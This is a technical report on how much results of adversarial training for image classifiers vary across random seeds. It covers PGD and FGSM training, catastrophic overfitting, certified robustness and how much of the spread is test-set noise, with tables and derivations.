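Gowal and colleagues made the clearest measurement of seed variance in PGD adversarial training, as a baseline for a paper on other topics. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and 36 million weights, ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 images from a large web collection, which a separate classifier had labelled.

| | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
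|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 58.41 ± 0.25% |
| Clean accuracy | 84.85 ± 1.20% | 90.93 ± 0.25% |
| Batch size | 128 | 1,024, half of them extra images |
| Weight updates | 78,000 | 19,500 |

PGD took ten steps of size 2/255 during training in both settings. The attack for the final evaluation was the combination mentioned above, on all 10,000 test images:

1. AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps from each of five starts.
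2. The same algorithm with AutoAttack's second, rescaling-proof loss, again with 100 steps and five starts.
3. MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class separately, with 200 steps and ten starts.

Gowal and colleagues tested this combination on two networks from other groups. It gave robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% under AutoAttack, so it is about as strong as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

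Throughout each run, they measured accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images and kept the checkpoint with the highest score rather than the final weights. The spread of 0.23 points therefore includes any luck in choosing the checkpoint. In other experiments, they used the better of two networks. It is not clear whether they also did this for each of the ten runs, which would narrow the spread slightly.

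Gowal and colleagues don't define the ± sign either. If their ±0.23 is a standard error, single runs have a standard deviation of 0.73 points, as calculated earlier, or 0.79 with extra images. In the same paper, they trained networks with five levels of label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and saw no clear correlation with robust accuracy. The five networks with extra images scored 58.86, 58.46, 58.34, 58.66 and 58.89%, a standard deviation of 0.24. If single runs varied by 0.79 points, five networks would have a standard deviation this small only 2 or 3% of the time. The five networks without extra images had a standard deviation of 0.40, which fits neither interpretation especially well, though smoothing may have had some effect. On balance, the ± figures are probably standard deviations (own calculations).

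On that reading, randomness in the attack has a standard deviation of 0.016 points and accounts for about 0.5% of the variance across ten runs, whose standard deviation is 0.23 points (own calculation). Running the attack more times on each network would not make the mean over runs noticeably more precise, so the same compute is better used for another training run.

Clean accuracy varied about five times as much as robust accuracy in the runs without extra images (standard deviations of 1.20 and 0.23 points). This may be because checkpoints were chosen by robust accuracy alone, and checkpoints that are about equally robust may still differ in clean accuracy. Either way, a method that appears to improve clean accuracy by a point without reducing robustness needs repeated runs as much as one that improves robustness by a point.

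### Other repeated runs

Studies devoted to seed variance in PGD adversarial training are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from baseline rows, appendices and ± columns in papers that propose something new, and it is usually based on three to five runs.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, give one of the larger sets of such figures. They compare training methods on three datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers, with 26,032 test images) and Tiny-ImageNet (small ImageNet photographs in 200 classes), and report the mean and standard deviation over three trials. The main text doesn't define a trial, but each one probably includes training a new network, because clean accuracy also varies between trials and would not if only the attack were repeated.

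The table shows their results for three training methods under the per-pixel budget, which is 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. Robust self-training adds training images labeled by another classifier. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks, which are PGD, AutoAttack and a third attack.

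| Dataset | Network | Training | Robust accuracy, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 44.9 ± 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 48.9 ± 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | Robust self-training | 54.9 ± 1.8% |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 46.2 ± 0.6% |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 49.9 ± 1.7% |
| SVHN with extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | Robust self-training | 60.9 ± 2.0% |
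| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | PGD | 29.6 ± 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | TRADES | 28.7 ± 0.9% |

Most of these standard deviations are larger than the 0.23 and 0.25 points that Gowal and colleagues reported. The two smaller sets of runs described earlier in the report are closer to those values. The five runs on long-tailed CIFAR-100 in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, and the four runs on CIFAR-10 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* had one of 0.20 points. Excluding methods whose runs sometimes collapse, the measured standard deviations range from 0.1 to 2.0 points.

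Madaan and colleagues (first row of the table) got 44.9% robust accuracy and Gowal and colleagues got 50.80%, though both trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 5.9-point difference is more than eight times the larger of the two standard deviations (own calculation), so the seed can't explain it. The attacks differ, but both evaluations are strong, and most of the gap probably comes from the training settings. A baseline copied from another paper can therefore be off by much more than its reported standard deviation.

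### Clean training and certified robustness

Seed variance is smaller in ordinary training on unaltered images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* summarises a 2021 study by Picard that trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the best was 0.5 points above the worst. That gap is about what a normal distribution would give, since 50 draws span about 4.5 standard deviations on average (own calculation). Picard considered this a problem because a gain of 0.5 points on ImageNet counts as a significant improvement.

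The best and worst of ten runs are typically about three standard deviations apart, so the ten baseline networks of Gowal and colleagues probably had a range of around 0.7 points (own calculation). That is more than the range Picard found across five times as many runs.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in several ways, including test-set size, which itself affects how much results vary between runs. Madaan and colleagues also trained the same networks without any attack, which allows a cleaner comparison. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of these networks on unaltered images (clean accuracy) had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the robust accuracy of the networks from PGD adversarial training. On SVHN, the figures were 0.1 and 0.6. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.4 compared with 0.1 for robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results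 fit the remark by Gowal and colleagues that adversarial training "is a bit more noisy than regular training", which is why they trained two networks per setting.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* studies seed variance directly, but for certified robustness, which rests on proofs instead of attacks. The paper trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and stopped each one at 99.4% clean accuracy. A verification program then had up to five minutes to find a proof for each of 100 test images. At one budget, the share of images with a proof had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks, while clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. In a frost-detection task on photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points,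 depending on the budget.

These numbers are not a good guide to PGD adversarial training. The ten networks were trained on unaltered images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so nothing in their training rewarded robustness, and how robust each one became plausibly depended largely on the seed. PGD adversarial training optimises accuracy under attack directly, and its spreads are correspondingly smaller. The measurements also differ, because verification counts a failed or unfinished proof against the network even if no harmful perturbation exists.

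### How well a few runs measure the spread

A standard deviation calculated from three runs is itself a rough estimate. If the results of single runs follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and s is the standard deviation calculated from n of them, then

$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{n-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the chi-square distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n−1 squared standard normal variables. Taking the 2.5% and 97.5% points of this distribution and solving for σ gives a 95% confidence interval:

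$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{n-1,\,0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{n-1,\,0.025}}}$$

The table gives the limits as multiples of s, and in points for s = 0.23 (own calculations).

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if s = 0.23 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s | 0.12 to 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.57 × s | 3.7 × s | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s | 0.14 to 0.66 |
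| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.84 × s | 1.25 × s | 0.19 to 0.29 |

The interval is lopsided, and the danger is on the upper side. Three runs can easily land close together by luck. For n = 3, the ratio s²/σ² follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the probability that s comes out below half of σ is

$$1 - e^{-1/4} = 0.22$$

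More than one in five three-run experiments will estimate the standard deviation at half its true value or less. With ten runs, the probability is about 1% (own calculations).

These limits change how the earlier figures should be read:

- The 0.1 points for PGD adversarial training on Tiny-ImageNet is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, so it is not good evidence that training there is unusually stable.
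- The 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 from the same paper has an interval of 0.4 to 4.4.
- The 0.016 points that Croce and colleagues found over four attack seeds could be as much as 0.06, which is still small.

All three are own calculations.

The certified robustness study used the same distribution to test whether the true standard deviation on the Mars photographs was larger than the gains that recent papers had claimed. The estimate from ten runs was 11.8 points, and the two largest gains were 9.85 and 8.5. The p-value was 0.046 against 8.5 but 0.17 against 9.85, so ten runs were not enough to show that the true standard deviation exceeded the largest gain.

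Measuring σ to within about 20% takes around 50 runs. The baseline of Gowal and colleagues takes an hour and a half per run on 32 TPU cores, so 50 runs would take 75 hours (own calculation) for one setting of one method.

Pooling standard deviations across methods gives a better estimate of the spread without more runs. If a paper reports standard deviations for k methods with n runs each, and the methods can be assumed to have the same true spread, the square root of the average squared standard deviation has k(n−1) degrees of freedom instead of n−1. That assumption is hard to check with three runs per method. On SVHN, the seven methods of Madaan and colleagues with substantial robust accuracy had standard deviations from 0.2 to 2.7 points, but seven methods with identical true spreads would produce a range at least that wide about 9% of the time (own calculation).

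On CIFAR-10, the seven corresponding standard deviations lie between 0.5 and 1.3 points. Their pooled value is 0.75 points, with 14 degrees of freedom and an interval of 0.55 to 1.18. The interval for the ten runs by Gowal and colleagues is 0.16 to 0.42, which does not overlap with the pooled interval (own calculations). If the two groups measured the same thing, the seed variance of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 depends on the training settings as well as the method, so the spread for one training recipe is not a safe estimate for another.

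## Training that succeeds on some seeds and fails on others

A mean and standard deviation work well for runs that cluster around a typical value. Runs of PGD adversarial training usually fall within a few tenths of a point of each other, and at worst within about two points. But single-step adversarial training, which takes less compute, can produce a robust network with one seed and a network with no robustness at all with the next. Networks trained without any attack can also differ enormously in robustness, even when they are equally accurate on unaltered images.

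### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step as large as the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Adversarial training with FGSM needs two forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. But accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to almost 0% partway through FGSM training, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (2020) called catastrophic overfitting.

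Chao Pan, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 on all three seeds. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

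The collapsed network still resists FGSM because the FGSM step no longer points in a harmful direction. Pan found that the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the same two checkpoints. Accuracy was 86% even under a three-step PGD attack, which therefore did not reveal the collapse.

Catastrophic overfitting is sudden, unlike ordinary robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out. Catastrophic overfitting still has no agreed explanation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, write that a systematic account "remains absent" and propose one based on backdoors, hidden triggers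 that control a network's predictions. Pan attributes it to the weights drifting in directions that hardly change the training loss.

### Three seeds at 6/255

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and budgets, using three seeds for each combination. They tested each network at the budget it was trained for, with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The table shows robust accuracy for FGSM, for a variant that takes its step from a random starting point, and for ten-step PGD.

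| Budget | FGSM | FGSM with random start | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.38 ± 0.22% | 80.9 ± 0.13% | 81.18 ± 0.57% |
| 4/255 | 69.59 ± 0.25% | 68.23 ± 0.17% | 70.34 ± 0.26% |
| 6/255 | 38.69 ± 26.54% | 57.21 ± 0.17% | 60.59 ± 0.21% |
| 8/255 | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 52.58 ± 0.2% |

FGSM training is as repeatable across seeds as PGD training at 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, its standard deviation is about a hundred times larger, and at 8/255 every run fails.

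The three results behind 38.69 ± 26.54 can be worked out almost completely. Suppose that two runs scored a and one scored b. If the standard deviation divides by n rather than n−1, then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2a+b}{3}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}(a-b)$$

Solving these gives a = 57.5% and b = 1.2%. Two networks were about as robust as those trained with a random start, and one had collapsed (own calculation).

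The two good runs may have differed in accuracy, but this hardly matters. If the best run had matched the 60.59% of PGD training, the other two would have scored 54.1% and 1.3%. If only one run had been good, it would have needed to reach 76%, far above what PGD training achieves at this budget (own calculations).

The usual formula for the standard deviation divides by n−1, so dividing by n is an assumption, but other rows of the same tables support it. One method scored 9.55 ± 13.5% at a larger budget. For three scores that can't be negative, dividing by n gives a standard deviation of at most √2 times the mean, which is 13.5 here, and it reaches that limit only if two of the scores are zero. Dividing by n−1 would have given 16.5 for such scores (own calculations).

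No run scored near the mean of 38.69%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean, based on Student's t distribution, would run from −42% to 119% (own calculation). The formula assumes roughly normal results, but these fall into two separate clusters.

Clean accuracy would not have exposed the failure. It was 87.99 ± 1.3% over the same three runs, which is consistent with two runs at 87.1% and one at 89.8% (own calculation). If the 89.8% run was the one that collapsed, as the rise that Pan observed suggests, then selecting the run with the highest clean accuracy would have picked the network with almost no robustness.

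The same reconstruction works elsewhere in the tables:

- On CIFAR-100 at 6/255, FGSM training of a smaller network (PreActResNet-18) gave 10.93 ± 14.64%, which fits one run near 32% and two below 1%.
- On SVHN at 6/255, a method called GradAlign, designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, gave 39.53 ± 14.89%. This fits two runs near 50% and one near 18%.

Both are this report's own calculations. The bad SVHN run failed in a different way. De Jorge and colleagues report that some seeds in this experiment converged to a network that gives nearly every image the same label. Attacks rarely change its prediction, so it keeps a robust accuracy of nearly 20% without having learned anything useful.

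Some failures are only partial. FGSM training of the smaller network on SVHN at 4/255 gave 13.61 ± 5.83% over three runs, so no run can have scored above 21.9% (own calculation), while other methods reached about 72%. All three runs were damaged, but by different amounts, so counting failures requires a stated threshold.

### Reporting the failure rate

If a run collapses with probability f, scoring b, and otherwise scores a, the standard deviation across runs is

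$$(a-b)\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

This is zero when no run fails or every run fails. It is largest when half the runs fail, at about 28 points for the values of a and b above (own calculation). The ±0.0 at 8/255 therefore means the method fails on every run, and the ±26.54 at 6/255 mostly reflects how often it fails.

With three runs, the simplest remedy is to print all three scores. With more runs, a paper can give the number that collapsed and the mean and standard deviation of the rest. For FGSM at 6/255, this would read "one of three runs collapsed to about 1%, and the other two scored about 57%". The median alone would be about 57%, which would hide the failure.

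The failure rate also affects how much compute the method needs. If a third of runs fail and a PGD test catches each failure, a usable network takes 1.5 runs on average. That is equivalent to three passes per weight update, compared with eleven for PGD training, though the networks that pass the test are about three points less robust than PGD-trained ones (own calculations).

Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a failure rate. The Wilson interval for one failure in three is 6% to 79%. If the true rate were one in three, all three runs would succeed 30% of the time, and the table would show a small standard deviation that misleadingly suggests training is reliable (own calculations).

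Published failure rates are hard to find, although later papers agree that the problem persists:

- *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used five seeds and found that a random start does not prevent collapse at larger budgets.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that collapse "still happens on occasion" even with the recommended settings.
- Pan gives an actual rate: a newer single-step method, before the addition of a safeguard, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs.

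Pan's safeguard keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to it whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images drops sharply. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed. If the safeguard did nothing and half of all runs still failed, all four would survive 6% of the time (own calculation), so the count alone is only moderate evidence. The case is stronger because measurements showed that the averaged weights stayed robust while the ordinary weights collapsed.

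de Jorge and colleagues have more runs behind their own method, which adds strong random noise to each image before the FGSM step. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, none of its 24 runs (eight budgets with three seeds each) collapsed. This puts a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the average failure rate over those budgets (own calculation).

A failure rate applies only to the settings that produced it. FGSM with a random start trained successfully at 8/255 on the smaller network, reaching 46.08 ± 0.18% robust accuracy, but failed on every seed with the WideResNet. De Jorge and colleagues also cite reports that longer training makes collapse more likely.

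Checkpoint selection can also hide a collapse. The protocol that Pan follows keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10. If a run collapses at epoch 20, it may select a fairly robust network from epoch 19, and the results table will show nothing unusual. To count failures under this protocol, researchers have to look at robust accuracy throughout training.

### Certified robustness of ten small networks

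In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao found large differences between seeds, but no sudden collapse, among ten small MNIST networks trained without any attack. The previous section gives their results for one budget.

Le and Cao allowed five minutes per proof because, in an annual competition for verification programs, the one they used (α,β-CROWN) solved nearly everything it could solve within that time. They repeated the verification at several budgets:

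| Budget | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Le and Cao emphasise that certified robustness varied 360 to 500 times as much as clean accuracy. Part of that contrast comes from stopping every run at the same test accuracy, which forced the clean accuracies close together but did not constrain robustness in the same way.

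However, the differences between the MNIST networks are not an accident of which 100 images were used. Le and Cao split the images into two halves and compared the number of proofs each network got in each half. Across the ten networks, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966. On the Mars frost photographs, where the spread was smaller, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so the choice of images probably accounts for more of that spread.

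### Why the spread peaks in the middle

Every network's certified robustness falls from near 100% to near 0% as the budget grows. Suppose that all seeds give the same falling curve c(ε), but that seed j shifts it sideways by an amount $t_j$. For small shifts, the standard deviation of certified robustness at a fixed budget is approximately

$$\mathrm{SD} \approx |c'(\varepsilon)| \times \mathrm{SD}(t_j)$$

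where c′(ε) is the slope of the curve. Where the curve is flat, shifting it changes little, and all ten networks score about the same. Where it is steep, a small shift moves many images from proved to unproved.

The MNIST average falls by 59.3 points between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. The standard deviation of 28.9 points at 0.007 is therefore equivalent to shifting the curve by about 0.001 along the budget axis, which is 14% of the budget. For the Mars photographs at a budget of 0.0007, the standard deviation was 6.3 points and the slope about 6.9 points per 0.0001, so the equivalent shift is 13% of the budget (own calculations). These estimates are rough because the average curve is flatter than the individual ones. But they suggest that the MNIST spread is over four times as large mainly because the curve is steeper relative to the budget, not because the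 seed matters more.

### How far the warning carries

PGD adversarial training differs in both factors of the formula. Its networks are trained at the budget used for testing, where robust accuracy changes slowly with the budget. De Jorge and colleagues report that PGD-trained WideResNets scored 60.59% at 6/255 and 45.92% at 10/255, a drop of about 3.7 points per 1/255. Separate networks were trained for each budget, so this only approximates how a single network's accuracy changes with the test budget.

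With that slope, the 0.2-point standard deviation at 8/255 corresponds to a shift of 0.7% of the budget, and the 0.7 points that Madaan and colleagues found would correspond to 2.4%. A 14% shift, as on MNIST, would give a standard deviation of about 4 points (own calculations). The small shift at 8/255 is consistent with the earlier point that PGD training, unlike ordinary training, optimises robustness directly.

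The warning therefore applies more to networks that were not trained for the property being measured, such as ordinary networks tested for robustness, and perhaps PGD-trained networks tested at a much larger budget or against a different kind of perturbation. Their seed variance should be measured directly, because the figures for standard PGD evaluations may underestimate it.

Le and Cao also compared their standard deviations with the gains of 2.04 to 9.85 points claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. I don't think this comparison is fair, for three reasons.

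1. The claimed gains come from methods that train networks to be certifiable, and mostly from other benchmarks. The relevant spread is that of those methods on those benchmarks, which the comparison does not measure.
2. The standard deviation of 11.8 points for the Mars photographs is the largest of six budgets. The next largest is 6.3, and five of the 11 gains exceed it (own count).
3. The p-value of 0.046 against a gain of 8.5 points does not account for having picked the largest of the six.

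### Evidence from randomised smoothing

Work on a different kind of certificate suggests that seed variance is much smaller when training targets certified robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the correct label, and p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

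$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10. All seven train the network on noisy images because certification also uses noisy images. For each image, the paper estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

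Their main table gives one figure per method, so it does not show seed variance directly, but it limits how large that variance can plausibly be. The table below shows the share of images certified at one radius for each noise level. It separates the two simplest methods (training on noisy images alone, and adding a term that keeps predictions stable under noise) from the other five.

| Noise σ | Radius | Two simplest methods | Other five methods |
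|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.2–42.9% | 55.8–58.8% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 22.0–23.8% | 33.7–38.5% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 22.1–23.1% | 29.3–31.0% |

The same two groups appear at all three noise levels, each of which used separately trained networks. Within the group of five, the gap between the highest and lowest results is 1.7 to 4.8 points, depending on the noise level. If seeds alone caused a standard deviation of 6 points, as at most budgets on the Mars photographs, that gap would typically be about 14 points (own calculation). Jeong and colleagues used the best known settings for each earlier method, which may have narrowed the gap a little, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

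The curves are also shallower than on MNIST. For the method that Jeong and colleagues propose, at σ = 0.5, the certified share falls from 44.6% at radius 0.75 to 32.7% at radius 1.25. A 14% shift in radius at 1.0 would therefore change the certified share by about 3.3 points (own calculation), so even if seeds shifted the radius as much as on MNIST, the spread in certified share would be much smaller.

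This evidence makes seed variance of 12 or 29 points implausible for smoothed classifiers, but it doesn't show that small gains are real. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the new method is 1.3 points ahead of the next best, and a single figure for each method isn't enough to tell whether another seed would reverse the order.

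## How much seed variance is itself test-set noise

Two networks trained with different seeds can get different scores on the CIFAR-10 test set even if they would be equally accurate on unlimited images. Suppose each gets half of all images right under attack, but not the same half. By chance, a sample of 10,000 images will almost always contain more of one network's half than the other's, and that network will score higher. The spread between runs therefore combines differences in accuracy on the full image distribution with differences specific to the test images.

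If most of the spread is of the second kind, it is a form of test-set sampling error, and the binomial standard error of a single score already includes it. Jordan showed that almost all of the spread is of this kind for ordinary training on unaltered images. The evidence for PGD adversarial training is more limited and mixed.

### Sixty thousand runs per setting

Jordan trained a small network (ResNet-9) on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length that differed only in the seed. After 64 epochs, clean accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points above the worst.

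Jordan then split the test set into odd-numbered and even-numbered images, 5,000 in each half. If some seeds produce better networks, the runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other. This happened with short training, but the effect had nearly vanished after 64 epochs. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat that half's average by about 0.26 points (own calculation), but led by only 0.02 points on the second. The single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

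The same pattern holds for individual images. Each image i has an error rate $e_i$, the share of runs that misclassify it, which is near 0 for some images and near 1 for others. Jordan calls errors independent if, given these rates, knowing that a run misclassified one image doesn't help predict whether it misclassified another. For example, 36.2% of the runs got one test image right and 60.7% got another right. If errors were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. Only five of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

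Each image then behaves like a biased coin that every new run tosses afresh. The variance of one toss is $e_i(1-e_i)$, and the variances of independent tosses add up, so the variance of accuracy across runs on a fixed test set is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)$$

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, contribute nothing to the variance. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the 64-epoch networks, and Jordan observed 0.149.

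The small excess comes from real differences between runs. In general, the variance of accuracy on n images is a sum of n variances, one per image, and n(n−1) covariances between images, all divided by n². A network that is better overall is more likely to be right on both images of any pair, and the average covariance over random pairs is exactly the variance of distribution-wise accuracy, written τ² here. Subtracting the per-image variances leaves the covariances, which gives the estimate

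$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\hat p) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)\right)$$

For the 64-epoch networks, τ is 0.033 points. Real differences between runs therefore account for about a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

### Exceptions to independence

Jordan found this result in well-behaved training, and it fails in some other settings. The table shows the measured spread and the estimated τ in points. For the BERT rows, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model on about 3,700 sentence pairs.

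| Setting | Runs | Spread on the test set | Distribution-wise spread (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT, smaller version | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, larger version | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Networks trained for only four epochs differ in real quality, and so do those from the unstable training of the larger BERT. These differences can grow with little change in the standard deviation of test accuracy. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate for CIFAR-10, that standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimate of τ² rose fivefold.

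The other exception is distribution shift, where the test images come from a different source than the training images. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection meant to match ImageNet, the same 1,000 ImageNet networks had a distribution-wise spread of 0.071 points. On three sets of images chosen to differ from ImageNet, one of them sketches, the spread was between 0.179 and 0.257 points. Jordan does not know why a shift has this effect.

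### Splitting the binomial variance

The binomial standard error treats the network as fixed and the test images as random. To include the seed, pick a random run and a random image, and let e be the error rate of that image over runs. The average of e is 1−p, where p is the method's average accuracy. By the definition of variance,

$$\mathbb{E}[e(1-e)] + \mathrm{Var}(e) = \mathbb{E}[e] - \mathbb{E}[e^2] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] - \mathbb{E}[e]^2 = p(1-p)$$

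Dividing by n splits the binomial variance into two parts:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[e(1-e)]}{n}}_{\text{from the seed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{n}}_{\text{from which images were drawn}}$$

If errors are independent, the seed part equals the variance researchers see when they retrain a network and test it on the same images. The binomial formula also includes the image part, which stays constant when every run uses the same test set. This is why Jordan found that the formula overestimates the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5.

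Someone who wants a single error bar for both sources of noise might add the measured seed variance to the binomial variance. With independent errors, this counts the seed variance twice. If the runs do differ in distribution-wise accuracy, the variance of one run's score over new seeds and new test sets is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\tau^2$$

so only τ² needs to be added (own derivation from Jordan's results).

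### Numbers for robust accuracy

The ten baseline runs of Gowal and colleagues had a mean robust accuracy of 50.80% and a spread of 0.23 points. The remaining results are our own calculations from the formulas above and assume for now that the runs' errors under attack were independent.

1. The average of e(1−e) is n times the seed variance, or 10,000 × 0.0023² = 0.053.
2. Two runs give different results on an image with probability 2e(1−e), because either one can be the run that fails. On average, one network is right and the other wrong on 10.6% of the test images. These are called discordant images.
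3. The binomial variance per image is 0.508 × 0.492 = 0.250, which leaves 0.197 for the variance of e across images.

The seed would cause about 21% of the binomial variance and the choice of images the other 79%. In Jordan's clean networks, the seed's share is about 40% (own calculation). Errors under attack would therefore be more concentrated than clean errors on images that nearly every run gets wrong.

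This limits what averaging over seeds can achieve. The mean of m runs on one test set, taken as an estimate of the method's robustness on unlimited images, has the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{n} + \frac{s^2}{m}}$$

where s is the spread across runs. More runs shrink s²/m, but the image part stays. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which the whole 0.23 points comes from real differences between networks. All figures are standard errors in points (own calculations).

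| Runs averaged | Independent errors | Only real differences | Seed noise alone (s/√m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 |

If errors are independent, training more networks cannot reduce the standard error of one method's accuracy below 0.44 points. The 0.07 points for ten runs correctly estimates only how far the mean would move with ten new networks tested on the same 10,000 images.

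For a single run, the choice of column makes little difference. The 95% interval is ±0.98 points with independent errors and ±1.08 with only real differences. Adding the seed variance to the binomial variance also gives ±1.08. The case with only real differences is unrealistic because runs would have to agree on nearly every image and still differ in accuracy.

The limit of 0.44 depends on a spread estimated from ten runs, whose confidence interval is 0.16 to 0.42 points. At the lower end, about 5% of images would be discordant and the limit would be 0.47 points. At the upper end, the figures would be 35% and 0.27 points. Two other sets of repeated runs on CIFAR-10 give values within these ranges:

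- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of adversarial training with a ResNet-18, with a mean accuracy of 52.6% under PGD-100 and a standard deviation of 0.182 points. With independent errors, 6.6% of images would be discordant and the limit would be 0.46 points.
- *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports 54.44 ± 0.39% for ten WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with TRADES. If the ± sign means a standard deviation, 30% of images would be discordant and the limit would be 0.31 points.

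These are this report's own calculations. A disagreement rate of 30% is high. Two networks with the accuracy considered here would disagree on just under 50% of images if their errors were completely unrelated, but networks trained on the same photographs should share many of their failures. Part of the 0.39 points may well come from real differences between the runs.

### Spreads too large to be test-set noise

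The split of the binomial variance also limits test-set noise. Because the average of e(1−e) can't exceed p(1−p), independent errors can't produce a spread across runs larger than the binomial standard error, which is 0.50 points on 10,000 images.

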